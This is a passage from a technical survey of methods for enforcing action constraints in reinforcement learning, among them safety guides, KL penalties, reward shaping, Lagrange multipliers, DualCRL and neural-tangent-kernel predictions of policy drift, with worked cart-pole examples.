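Prescribed probabilities have the same problem. Suppose the designer requires the agent to push right with probability at least 0.95, and the program raises any lower value to 0.95. The agent then behaves the same whether the network outputs 0.6 or 0.7, so the gradient of the executed probability is zero.

Mixing avoids this. The agent takes the prescribed action with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws from the network, so the action's total probability is $0.95+0.05\,\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$. This meets the bound exactly, whereas a mask can meet it only by raising the probability to 1. The total still depends on the weights, but only weakly. When the network's own probability of a right push is 0.5, the derivative of the log-probability of that push with respect to its score shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.013. A left push keeps its full derivative of −0.5, but it happens on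 only 2.5% of visits. The network therefore learns slowly in that state, and the mixing has to stay on after training.

### A safety guide that the designer can remove

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) corrects the agent's actions during training and teaches the network to make the corrections unnecessary. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead with a model of the machine, carries out the first planned action and then plans again. The paper's safety guide uses this method to plan 15 steps ahead. It looks for the action distribution that is closest to the network's proposal while keeping the probability of leaving the safe set below 0.01 at every planned step. The plan must also end in a set of states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely.

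The agent samples from the corrected distribution $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and the network trains on the objective

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{safe}}}\Big[r(s,a)-\beta\,d\big(\pi^{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between the means and covariances of the two distributions, and $\beta$ was 1.5 in the experiment. Without this penalty on each repair, training would do little to correct the network's unsafe proposals, because the guide repairs them and the agent gets the reward anyway.

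Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a network that maximises this objective no longer needs the guide. If the guide still corrected the network's distributions in states the agent visits, a second network could propose the corrected distributions and earn the same reward without the penalty, so the first network would not be optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent any such policy and that training reaches the maximum. Until then, the agent samples from one distribution while the update trains another, as in naive masking, though the mismatch should shrink as the network improves.

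In the test, a simulated quadrotor had to hover near the ground without touching it or tilting more than 0.5 radians. The theory allows up to 1% of states to be unsafe, which would be 10,000 in a million training steps. Shrinking the safe set slightly prevented any violations over a million steps. With the guide removed, the trained agents lasted the full 250 steps per episode. These results come from the best five of ten seeds, so they are little evidence of how the other five performed. The guide's predictions also had no model error because the simulator used the same linear equations, but they would have some on a real quadrotor.

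### Learning from a policy that stays safe

Another way to protect the agent during training is to never let the learning policy act. Lim and colleagues' Safe-Support Q-Learning uses a fixed behaviour policy to collect all the data. Q-learning can use this data without a correction to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. REINFORCE would need a correction, because its gradient is an average over the current policy's own actions.

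The danger is that unsafe actions never appear in the data, so no bad outcome ever lowers their estimates. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise distance from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which they measure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that $\pi_b$ rarely takes. To keep it finite, they first give every action a small probability in $\pi_b$. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to

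$$\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

so a rare action needs a much higher estimated return to become likely.

Lim and colleagues tested the method over five seeds on the cart and pole, counting any lean beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policy was a network that imitated a standard feedback controller. With left and right pushes, the method reached optimal performance, while most of the other algorithms failed or were unstable on data from the same behaviour policy. Its largest pole angles were also smaller than theirs at most levels of return. It did poorly with continuous forces and a behaviour policy learned from recordings, which they attribute to a bad estimate of that policy. The trained agents still had some unsafe episodes. Safe data protects the machine during training, but the learned policy differs from the behaviour policy, so it needs to be tested separately.

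### Pulling the policy towards a reference

The same divergence can serve as a soft constraint in a policy gradient method. The designer writes the prescribed probabilities as a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and subtracts a penalty for each state in the list $\mathcal C$ of constrained states:

$$J(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{s\in\mathcal C}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

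If the reference pushes right with probability 0.95 and the network with 0.5, the penalty adds $0.74\lambda$ to the derivative for the right score and subtracts the same amount from the derivative for the left score. The program can compute this without running an episode, so the penalty also works in constrained states that the agent never visits. Unlike a mask, it trains the network itself, so the agent needs no rule at run time. But the penalty doesn't guarantee the constrained behaviour, and an untrained network still plays its first episode unprotected.

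An even simpler method is to add an imitation term, $w\log\pi(a^*\mid s,\theta)$, to the objective, where $a^*$ is the designer's action and $w$ is a positive weight. Its gradient has the same form as a REINFORCE term with a return of $w$. The safe returns of Varga and colleagues are in effect such weights, solved for again after every episode. With a fixed weight, the term keeps pushing the probability of $a^*$ towards 1, so it can't by itself hold that probability at a target such as 0.95.

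A fixed $\lambda$ is hard to choose because it has to compete with returns of unknown size. Suppose that the penalty counts on every visit, as in the method of Lim and colleagues, and that pushing left earns 10 more than pushing right. For the reference of 0.95, their formula gives these probabilities of pushing right:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
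| 100 | 0.945 |

No finite weight brings the probability to 0.95 while the reward favours the other push. A designer who accepted 0.9 would need a weight of about 13.4. If the difference in returns grew to 50, the same weight would give a probability of only 0.31. Such growth is likely on the cart and pole, where returns rise as the agent learns to keep the pole up for longer. A weight large enough for the end of training may be far too large at the beginning, when it can outweigh the reward in neighbouring states.

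If the penalty counts only once per listed state, as in the objective above, the number of visits also matters. The reward gradient opposes the penalty about forty times as strongly in a state the agent visits forty times per episode as in one it visits once. A single $\lambda$ can therefore be too weak for one constraint and too strong for another. This is a reason to adjust a separate weight for each constraint during training, as De Cooman and Suykens do with learned changes to the reward.

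## Changing the reward so that the constraint is obeyed

A policy gradient agent learns whatever behaviour its reward favours, so a designer can also enforce a rule by rewarding the agent for obeying it. In the cart and pole task, the agent might get an extra point whenever it pushes right while the pole leans right. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change. As with a fixed penalty weight, the difficulty is choosing the size of the bonus.

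### Hand-made bonuses

Suppose that in some state pushing left leads to an average return of 1 and pushing right to 3, and that the designer wants the agent to push left with probability at least 0.9. If the designer adds a bonus of less than 2 for pushing left, the best policy still always pushes right, and if the bonus is more than 2, the best policy always pushes left. At exactly 2 the actions are equally good, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose 0.9 over any other probability. The bonus needed to make the actions equal is the gap between their values without it, and that gap changes during training as the agent gets better at the rest of the episode.

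A bonus can also distort behaviour elsewhere. If the agent receives it on every visit, returning to the state repeatedly may yield more reward than doing the task. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) warn in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses can make an agent prolong an episode and penalties can make it try to end the episode early. On the cart and pole, if the penalties outweigh the reward of 1 per step, the agent gets a higher total reward by letting the pole fall quickly than by keeping it up.

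Roy and colleagues also measured how hard it is to pick the penalty weights by hand. In their Arena environment, a simulated video game character has to reach a goal tile. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for three million steps each time. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced an agent that obeyed the rule, and many of these agents also navigated well. With the lava rule added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have contained a good combination, but every additional rule multiplies the number of runs by seven.

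### Shaping that keeps the optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that an agent cannot exploit by going in circles. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how good the state is, and every move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

For the cart and pole, the potential could be highest when the pole is upright, so that the agent gains by straightening the pole and pays when it lets the pole lean. Over an episode of $n$ steps, each potential that one step adds is subtracted at the next, and only the two ends remain:

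$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k F(s_k,s_{k+1})=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Every policy then loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, from a given starting state, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the ranking stays the same even if the potential is a bad guess. Single moves within a loop can still earn a positive bonus (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

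Shaping can still make learning faster. In REINFORCE, it subtracts a number that depends only on the state from each return. Suppose $\gamma=1$, the returns are 1 for left and 3 for right, and the policy gives each push a probability of 0.5. Without shaping, a right push raises the right score by $1.5\alpha$ and a left push lowers it by $0.5\alpha$, for an average increase of $0.5\alpha$. A potential of 2 turns the returns into −1 and 1, so either push raises the right score by $0.5\alpha$. The average update is the same, but individual updates no longer depend on which action the agent drew. Real returns vary for other reasons too, so some noise would remain, and a poor potential can add noise. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) quotes a remark by Ng and colleagues that the agent would then have only the non-zero action values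 left to learn.

Shaping cannot enforce a rule that conflicts with the reward, because it shifts both action values by the same amount. With a potential of 2, the values of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, so pushing right is still better by 2, as it would be with any other potential. Ng and colleagues proved, in the second half of their theorem, that any bonus of a different form changes the optimal policy in some environment, apart from a simple rescaling of the whole reward.

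With a potential that depends on the action, the designer could favour the left push directly, but this lowers each action value by $\Phi(s,a)$. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that to keep the optimal policy, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it chooses an action, and this cancels the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed converting any bonus into a potential that also changes with time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy, and they instead shrink the bonus to zero during training. This suits a designer who only wants to give the agent a hint, but a prescription that has to hold at the end of training needs a bonus that stays.

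### Letting the algorithm set the price

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the hand-picked weight with one that the algorithm adjusts. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ its expected total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ the limit on that cost. The multipliers $\lambda_k\ge0$ combine them into one function:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

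Training alternates between two kinds of step. The policy moves to increase $\mathcal L$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R-\sum_k\lambda_kC_k$. Then each multiplier moves to decrease it:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate. The weight on a cost rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

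Suppose that in the state with values 1 and 3, a right push has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.1, and the agent passes through the state once per episode. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent learns to push right almost always. Its expected cost per episode is then close to 1, and the multiplier rises. When the multiplier passes 2, pushing left has the higher value after the penalty, and the probability of pushing right begins to fall. Once that probability is below 0.1, the multiplier falls too. Both stop changing when the multiplier is 2 and the agent pushes right with probability 0.1, so the algorithm has found the gap between the two values, which the designer didn't know. It can also oscillate around this point for a long time.

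The best policy in this example has to be random, because always pushing right breaks the limit and always pushing left yields less return than the limit allows. An unconstrained Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but Roy and colleagues note that a constrained one may not.

Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues (2017), handles the same kind of limit differently. Roy and colleagues group it with methods that first improve the reward and then project the policy back towards the permitted set. It aims to keep the limit approximately satisfied during training, whereas a multiplier method can exceed the limit while the multiplier is still rising. The limit still applies to an expected total, so the algorithm alone doesn't fix an action's probability in a particular state.

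### Limits that read as frequencies

Even with learned prices, the designer has to choose the limits, and a limit on an arbitrary cost is hard to judge. Roy and colleagues therefore allow only costs that are 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. If $Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$, the expected total of such a cost is

$$J_{C_k}(\pi)=Z\cdot\Pr(\text{the agent shows behaviour }k)$$

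where the probability refers to a step drawn from the agent's episodes, with later steps counting less. Dividing the limit by $Z$ gives a number between 0 and 1, which the designer can read as a frequency: "in lava for at most 1% of steps". In practice, their program drops the discounting and averages the cost over the latest batch of steps. To demand a behaviour, the designer limits how often it is absent, for example by allowing the agent to look away from the marker for at most 10% of steps.

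If the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, its multiplier can become so large that training breaks down. Roy and colleagues prevent this by passing the multipliers through a softmax, so that they and the weight of the main reward always add up to 1. To test this, they imposed an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. Training stayed stable with the softmax, but without it the multiplier kept growing and performance collapsed.

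Because the total weight is fixed, little is left for the agent's actual task while it is breaking constraints. Roy and colleagues trained agents in the Arena with five constraints: the three rules from the grid search, a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground. The agents learned to obey all five but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then added a success constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the agents met all the limits and completed the task. The agents learned fastest when the multiplier of the success constraint could also raise the weight of the main reward, which gives feedback on progress at every step.

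These results are averages over five random seeds of SAC, and a version based on TD3 also worked. In a larger environment with buildings and uneven terrain, an agent learned to navigate under four constraints, though it needed up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%. The comparison with the hand-picked weights isn't quite fair, because the five-constraint agents trained for ten million steps instead of three million and had the success constraint to help them. Still, the method handled five constraints in a single run, while 343 runs with fixed weights failed on three constraints.

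### From an average to a single state

Roy and colleagues limit the average frequency of a behaviour over everything the agent does. In the Arena, each multiplier update uses the last 2,000 steps, so a limit of 1% allows 20 steps in lava. These can be brief contacts in different episodes or one long stay in a single episode.

For the rule about the leaning pole, this average has the same weakness as any limit on expected cost, because it depends on how often the agent visits the constrained states. If the pole leans far to the right in 1% of steps, limiting wrong pushes there to 0.05% of all steps caps their probability in those states at 0.05. If visits rose to 4% of steps, the same limit would cap the probability at 0.0125, and if they dropped below 0.05%, any probability would satisfy the limit.

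A different cost removes this dependence. In one constrained state $s^*$, let a left push cost 0.95 and a right push cost −0.05, let everything else cost 0, and set the limit to 0. Without discounting, the expected total is

$$(\text{expected visits to }s^*)\times\big(\pi(\text{left}\mid s^*)-0.05\big)$$

This is at most 0 exactly when the probability of the wrong push is at most 0.05, however often the agent visits $s^*$, provided it visits at all. Each state needs its own cost and multiplier, because sharing them would let the agent make up for too many left pushes in one state by making fewer in another.

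### Action bounds as a change to the reward

De Cooman and Suykens derive this kind of constraint in general, in a method that they call DualCRL. They describe a policy by its visitation densities:

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s),\qquad p(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Both add up to 1. The expected return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the sum of $p(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $p$. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program:

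$$\max_{p\ge0,\,d}\ \sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(s,a)=d(s),$$

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\iota(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')$$

Here $\iota(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s$. The last line ensures that the agent can be in a state only if it started there or transitioned into it.

A bound on $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a bound on the ratio of $p(s,a)$ to $d(s)$, and a ratio isn't linear. Multiplying the bound by $d(s)$ makes it linear:

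$$d(s)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)\ \le\ p(s,a)\ \le\ d(s)\,\pi_U(a\mid s)$$

Now each lower bound gets a multiplier $r_L(s,a)\ge0$ and each upper bound gets a multiplier $r_U(s,a)\ge0$. They add two terms to the objective:

$$\sum_{s,a}r_L(s,a)\big[p(s,a)-d(s)\pi_L(a\mid s)\big]+\sum_{s,a}r_U(s,a)\big[d(s)\pi_U(a\mid s)-p(s,a)\big]$$

Since $d(s)$ is the sum of $p(s,b)$ over all actions $b$, everything can be sorted by the density it multiplies. The factor in front of $p(s,a)$ is then a new reward:

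$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+r_L(s,a)-\sum_b r_L(s,b)\,\pi_L(b\mid s)-r_U(s,a)+\sum_b r_U(s,b)\,\pi_U(b\mid s)$$

The constraints have become a learned bonus for actions that the policy takes too rarely and a learned penalty for those it takes too often, each with an average to offset it. The dual of the linear program is a problem about state values. It looks for the multipliers and values that minimise the expected value of the starting state, while the value of every state must be at least what each action offers under the new reward:

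$$v(s)\ \ge\ \tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[v(s')\big]\quad\text{for every }a$$

For fixed multipliers, this is ordinary value learning. De Cooman and Suykens start from the value problem, so they call the visitation problem the dual.

In the state where left is worth 1 and right is worth 3, the bound requires the agent to push left with probability at least 0.9. The multiplier for this bound is 2, and the average to subtract is $2\times0.9=1.8$:

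| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 1 | 3 |
| With a bonus of 2 for left | 3 | 3 |
| After subtracting 1.8 from both | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An agent that pushes left with probability 0.9 earns $0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2$ there on average, so the last row gives the state its true value. Without the subtraction, the state would appear to be worth 3. An agent choosing earlier between this state and another worth 2 would then choose this one and lose an average of 0.8 each time. With the subtraction, a left push earns 0.2 more than its original reward and a right push earns 1.8 less. At the required probabilities these changes cancel on average, because $0.9\times0.2=0.1\times1.8$.

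When actions tie, a policy that always chooses an action with the highest adjusted value can violate the constraint, although De Cooman and Suykens conclude that such policies solve the constrained problem. Here both actions are worth 1.2, so always pushing right is such a policy, and it violates the bound. The value-based version of their algorithm divides the probability equally among tied actions, so it would give each action a probability of 0.5. They recommend actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its action values, whenever the best policy might have to be random.

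With an actor-critic method, the multiplier $r_L$ has to change during training to bring the probability of pushing left to 0.9. On average, each visit to the state changes $r_L$ in proportion to $\pi_L-\pi$, the shortfall from the bound. If the agent pushes left with probability 0.5, the multiplier rises by $0.4\eta$ per visit, and if it does so with probability 0.95, the multiplier falls by $0.05\eta$ until it reaches 0. A lower bound therefore eventually stops affecting the reward if the agent would exceed it anyway. De Cooman and Suykens prove that at the optimum, the only bounds that change the reward are those the policy meets exactly. If the learning rate $\eta$ is too low, the agent violates the bounds for a long time. If it is too high, the reward changes faster than the value estimates can follow, and training can become unstable.

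### What the tests of DualCRL cover

De Cooman and Suykens tested action bounds in Cliff Walking, the grid in which the agent must move down with probability at least 0.5 in most of the top row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100. By the end of training, the agent had settled on the shorter path near the cliff.

This is only weak evidence that the method can enforce a bound that conflicts with the reward. The shorter path earns more reward anyway, and the influence of the teacher policy was shrinking at the same time. De Cooman and Suykens don't report a run without the bound or how closely the agent complied with it. A stronger test would require a move that reduces the reward, in a state that the agent can't avoid.

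The bounds also take effect only in states the agent visits. If it never visits a state, $d(s)$ is 0 and the constraint becomes $0\le0\le0$, which any action probabilities satisfy. The proofs avoid this by assuming that an episode can start in any state. A good cart-pole policy rarely lets the pole lean far, so the multipliers for large leans would get few updates, and a sudden knock might put the agent in a state where training never enforced the rule. Starting some episodes in the constrained states would help, if the machine or simulator allows it. The safe returns of Varga and colleagues don't depend on visits, because the algorithm calculates them for every listed state after each episode.

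The Pendulum experiment used neural networks and continuous actions, but it constrained only angular velocity and visits to certain states. The action bounds were therefore tested only on a small grid, with a separate table entry for each state and action. De Cooman and Suykens say their derivation would also work with sampled returns, as in REINFORCE, instead of a learned value estimate, but they did not try it. The change to the reward would then enter the return of the constrained step and of every step before it. Sampled returns are noisy, and the gap between action values can grow quickly as the agent improves, so a slowly changing multiplier might lag behind.

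### Convex constraints in general

The action bounds are linear in the visitation density, which makes them a special case of convex constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) reduces problems with such constraints to ordinary reinforcement learning. At every step the agent records a vector of measurements $\mathbf z$, such as the distance it travelled and whether it hit a rock, and the expected discounted totals must lie in a convex set that the designer chooses. The algorithm treats this as a repeated game. One player picks weights $\lambda$ that penalise the current departure from the set, and the other uses any standard method to train a policy on the reward $-\lambda\cdot\mathbf z$. The first player then adjusts the weights by a gradient step. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture of all $T$ policies. If the set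 is feasible and each round's training and measurement are exact, the distance between the mixture's totals and the set shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. This is a weakness when the rule concerns a single state. If nine policies in ten always push left in that state and the tenth always pushes right, the mixture pushes left with probability 0.9 on average, but in one episode out of ten it wrongly pushes right at every visit. Dividing the mixture's $p(s,a)$ by its $d(s)$ would give a single policy that pushes left with probability 0.9 at each visit, but in a large state space the designer would first have to estimate both densities.

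Other researchers changed the objective instead of the constraints. Miryoosefi and colleagues mention that Hazan and colleagues (2018) had already given an algorithm for maximising a concave function of the visitation density, such as its entropy. De Cooman and Suykens cite later work that replaces expected reward with such a function, including Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Zahavy and colleagues (2021). The function can reward an agent for visiting the states evenly or for resembling an expert, goals that a fixed reward per step does not express directly. De Cooman and Suykens place their own problems in this family and concentrate on constraints they can translate into an explicit change to the reward.

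## Predicting how one update changes the policy in other states

All states share the network's weights, so updating on an episode in which the pole hardly leaned also changes what the agent would do when the pole leans far. An update can therefore break a constraint even if the agent never visited the constrained state.

A policy with two weights shows the effect. Two numbers describe each state, and their weighted sum is the gap between the right and left scores. In the constrained state $s^*$, described by (0.8, 0.6), the agent pushes right with probability 0.95, exactly the required minimum. In another state $s_1$, described by (1, 0), it pushes right with probability 0.6. The agent plays an episode with a single left push in $s_1$ and gets a return of 50. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update lowers the first weight by $0.01\times50\times0.6=0.3$ and leaves the second unchanged. The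 gap in $s^*$ falls by $0.8\times0.3=0.24$, which lowers the probability of pushing right there to 0.937 and violates the constraint, even though the agent never visited $s^*$ during the episode.

Varga and colleagues predict this drift for every constrained state before each update, so that the algorithm can choose safe returns that correct it.

### From the returns to the change in probability

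The prediction starts with the weight change that REINFORCE makes after an episode $e$ of $n$ steps. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, this change is

$$\Delta\theta_e=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{G(k)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)}\,\nabla\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $G(k)$ is the return of step $k$, and each gradient $\nabla$ is a list of derivatives, one per weight. If the weight change is small, the probability of any action $a$ in any state $s$ changes by approximately

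$$\Delta\pi(a\mid s)\approx\nabla\pi(a\mid s,\theta)^\top\Delta\theta_e$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion: multiply each weight's change by the derivative with respect to that weight, and add the products. Substituting the sum for $\Delta\theta_e$ gives

$$\Delta\pi(a\mid s)\approx\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Theta\big((s,a),(s_k,a_k)\big)\,\frac{1}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)}\,G(k)$$

$$\Theta\big((s,a),(s',a')\big)=\nabla\pi(a\mid s,\theta)^\top\,\nabla\pi(a'\mid s',\theta)$$

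The table $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. An entry is large and positive if the same weight changes raise both probabilities, negative if weight changes that raise one probability lower the other, and zero if training on one pair leaves the other unchanged to first order.

In the two-weight example, the kernel entry for pushing right in $s^*$ and pushing left in $s_1$ is −0.00912. The left push had a probability of 0.4, which has an inverse of 2.5, so the predicted change is $0.01\times(-0.00912)\times2.5\times50=-0.0114$. The true change is −0.0127. The prediction is about 10% too small because the softmax curve bends over a step of this size. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error is about 1%.

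Varga and colleagues state the result as three theorems, which differ in the probabilities they cover. Theorem 2 applies to the actions that the agent took in the episode. In matrix form, with the learning rate restored,

$$\Delta\boldsymbol\pi\approx\alpha\,\Theta\,\Pi^{-1}\,\mathbf G$$

where $\Delta\boldsymbol\pi$ lists the $n$ changes, $\Theta$ is the $n\times n$ kernel table for the episode's state-action pairs, $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities of the actions taken, and $\mathbf G$ lists the returns.

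Theorem 3 extends this to all $n_A$ actions in the visited states. The return vector now has $n_An$ entries. For each step, the entry for the action taken holds the return, and the entries for the other actions are zero. An action the agent didn't take therefore contributes nothing to the update, although its probability still changes. For a 200-step cart-pole episode with two actions, the kernel table is 400 by 400.

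Theorem 4 covers a state $s_0$ that the agent didn't visit. The proof appends $s_0$ to the episode with a return of zero for every action. The extra state then has no influence on the weights, but it gets its own rows in the table, and those rows give the change in its $n_A$ probabilities:

$$\Delta\boldsymbol\pi(s_0)\approx\alpha\,\vartheta(s_0)\,\Pi^{-1}\,\mathbf G$$

The $n_A \times n_An$ matrix $\vartheta(s_0)$ contains the kernel entries between $s_0$ and the visited states. $\Pi$ and $\mathbf G$ now cover all actions, as in Theorem 3.

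The published theorems omit the learning rate, $\alpha$. Varga and colleagues include it in the update rule but drop it when they pass to gradient flow, which idealises learning as a smooth path made of infinitely many, infinitely small updates. One unit of time along that path corresponds to $1/\alpha$ small updates, so a single update advances by only $\alpha$. If a program uses the formula to choose returns and leaves out $\alpha$ at a learning rate of 0.0001, the returns it finds will produce one ten-thousandth of the intended change.

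With a softmax policy, $\nabla\pi$ contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels the inverse probability, so a rare action does not cause an enormous change merely because its inverse probability is large. The inverse becomes infinite at a probability of 0, but a program can avoid the division by computing $\nabla\log\pi$ directly.

### The drift as a single inner product

To predict the drift at the constrained states, Varga and colleagues evaluate the kernel between each of these states and each step of the episode. With 18 constraints and 200 steps, this takes 3,600 inner products for the actions taken, or 7,200 for both actions. On Lunar Lander, they kept only every tenth step to reduce the computation.

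A cheaper calculation follows from the formula, although Varga and colleagues don't use it. The sum over the episode's steps is already contained in the weight change $\Delta\theta_e$, which REINFORCE has to compute anyway. For a constraint on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the predicted drift is therefore

$$d_i=\nabla\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)^\top\Delta\theta_e$$

In the example, the gradient at $s^*$ is (0.038, 0.0285) and the weight change is (−0.3, 0), so their inner product is again −0.0114. For the cart and pole, the program computes 18 gradients and 18 inner products however long the episode lasts, so it doesn't have to discard steps to save kernel evaluations. It still has to compute the 18-by-18 kernel among the constrained states, because safe returns in one of them also change the others.

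Both versions assume plain gradient ascent. Many programs instead use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to earlier gradients. The inner product would still give the drift from an episode if the program calculated it with the optimiser's own weight change. But the total drift would no longer be the sum of the separate effects of the episode and the safe returns, because the optimiser rescales their combined gradient.

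### What small steps and a wide network contribute

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel to describe how a network's outputs change during gradient descent. In a finite network, the kernel starts out random and changes as the weights change. The paper proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed table and keeps it throughout training, provided that the activation function is smooth and the total size of the training signal stays bounded. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) points out that a constant kernel means the network is linear in its weights.

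Varga and colleagues approximate this setting with a hidden layer of 5,000 neurons. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* lists further conditions of the full theory, including infinitely small steps and infinite training time, and no real training run meets them.

The constrained algorithm can do without a constant kernel. It predicts one update, carries it out and then computes new gradients for the next, so the kernel may change from episode to episode. Only the error within a single update has to stay small. Its leading term is

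$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the whole weight change and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the probability with respect to the weights. For given returns, this term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the predicted change shrinks only in proportion to it. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the relative error about ten times smaller, as in the two-weight example.

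Width helps by making the second derivatives smaller. For networks with a linear output layer and hidden layers of width $m$, Liu and colleagues show that the overall size of the second derivatives falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, while the gradient stays the same size. Second derivatives should therefore be about a tenth as large in a network with hidden layers of 5,000 neurons as in one with hidden layers of 50.

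If a network has a nonlinear output layer, such as a softmax, the kernel of its outputs changes during training even at infinite width. With two actions and a probability $p$ of pushing right, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score gap. In the kernel of the probabilities, a state's entry with itself therefore contains the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$. This factor is 0.0625 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0023 at $p=0.95$, so the entry shrinks about 28-fold even if the kernel of the scores doesn't change. A program that kept the first episode's kernel would badly overestimate later changes.

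The softmax also links the outputs, because probabilities have to sum to 1 and an increase in one requires a decrease in the others. Varga and colleagues cite a claim by Jacot and colleagues that a network with several outputs behaves like several independent networks. In the infinite-width limit, this is true of the raw scores but not of the probabilities.

With two actions, a program can avoid the softmax error by predicting the score gap instead of the probability. A probability of at least 0.95 is equivalent to a gap of at least 2.94. In the example, the gap is linear in the weights, so the predicted change of −0.24 is exact, and applying the softmax to the new gap gives the correct probability of 0.937. In a real network, the scores are not linear in the weights, so some error would remain.

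Varga and colleagues describe their slow updates as lazy learning. The usual term is lazy training, which *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines more strictly. During training, a network and its linear approximation around the starting weights always follow similar paths at first, and training is lazy if the paths stay close until it stops. A low learning rate alone doesn't guarantee this, because many small steps can add up to a large change. Chizat and colleagues show that a model can also train lazily without being very wide if its output is multiplied by a large factor and starts near zero.

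Chizat and colleagues found that common image-recognition networks performed worse when training was lazy, meaning the weights stayed close to their starting values. In some cases the networks did no better than classical linear methods. A policy network can still move far from its starting weights in small steps if the gradients are recomputed after every episode.

### The accuracy test

To test the prediction, Varga and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent on the cart and pole for 100 episodes at each of three learning rates. After every update, they compared the predicted change in the policy with the actual change, both averaged over the states in the episode. The predictions became more accurate as the learning rate fell, and at 0.001 the error was about 0.05% of the actual change. Besides the linear approximation, they mention rounding and the ReLU activation function, which has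 no derivative at zero, as sources of error.

It isn't clear which learning rate was used in the main experiments. The main text gives 0.0001, but the appendix with this test gives 0.001. If the lower value is correct, the error from curvature should be smaller still.

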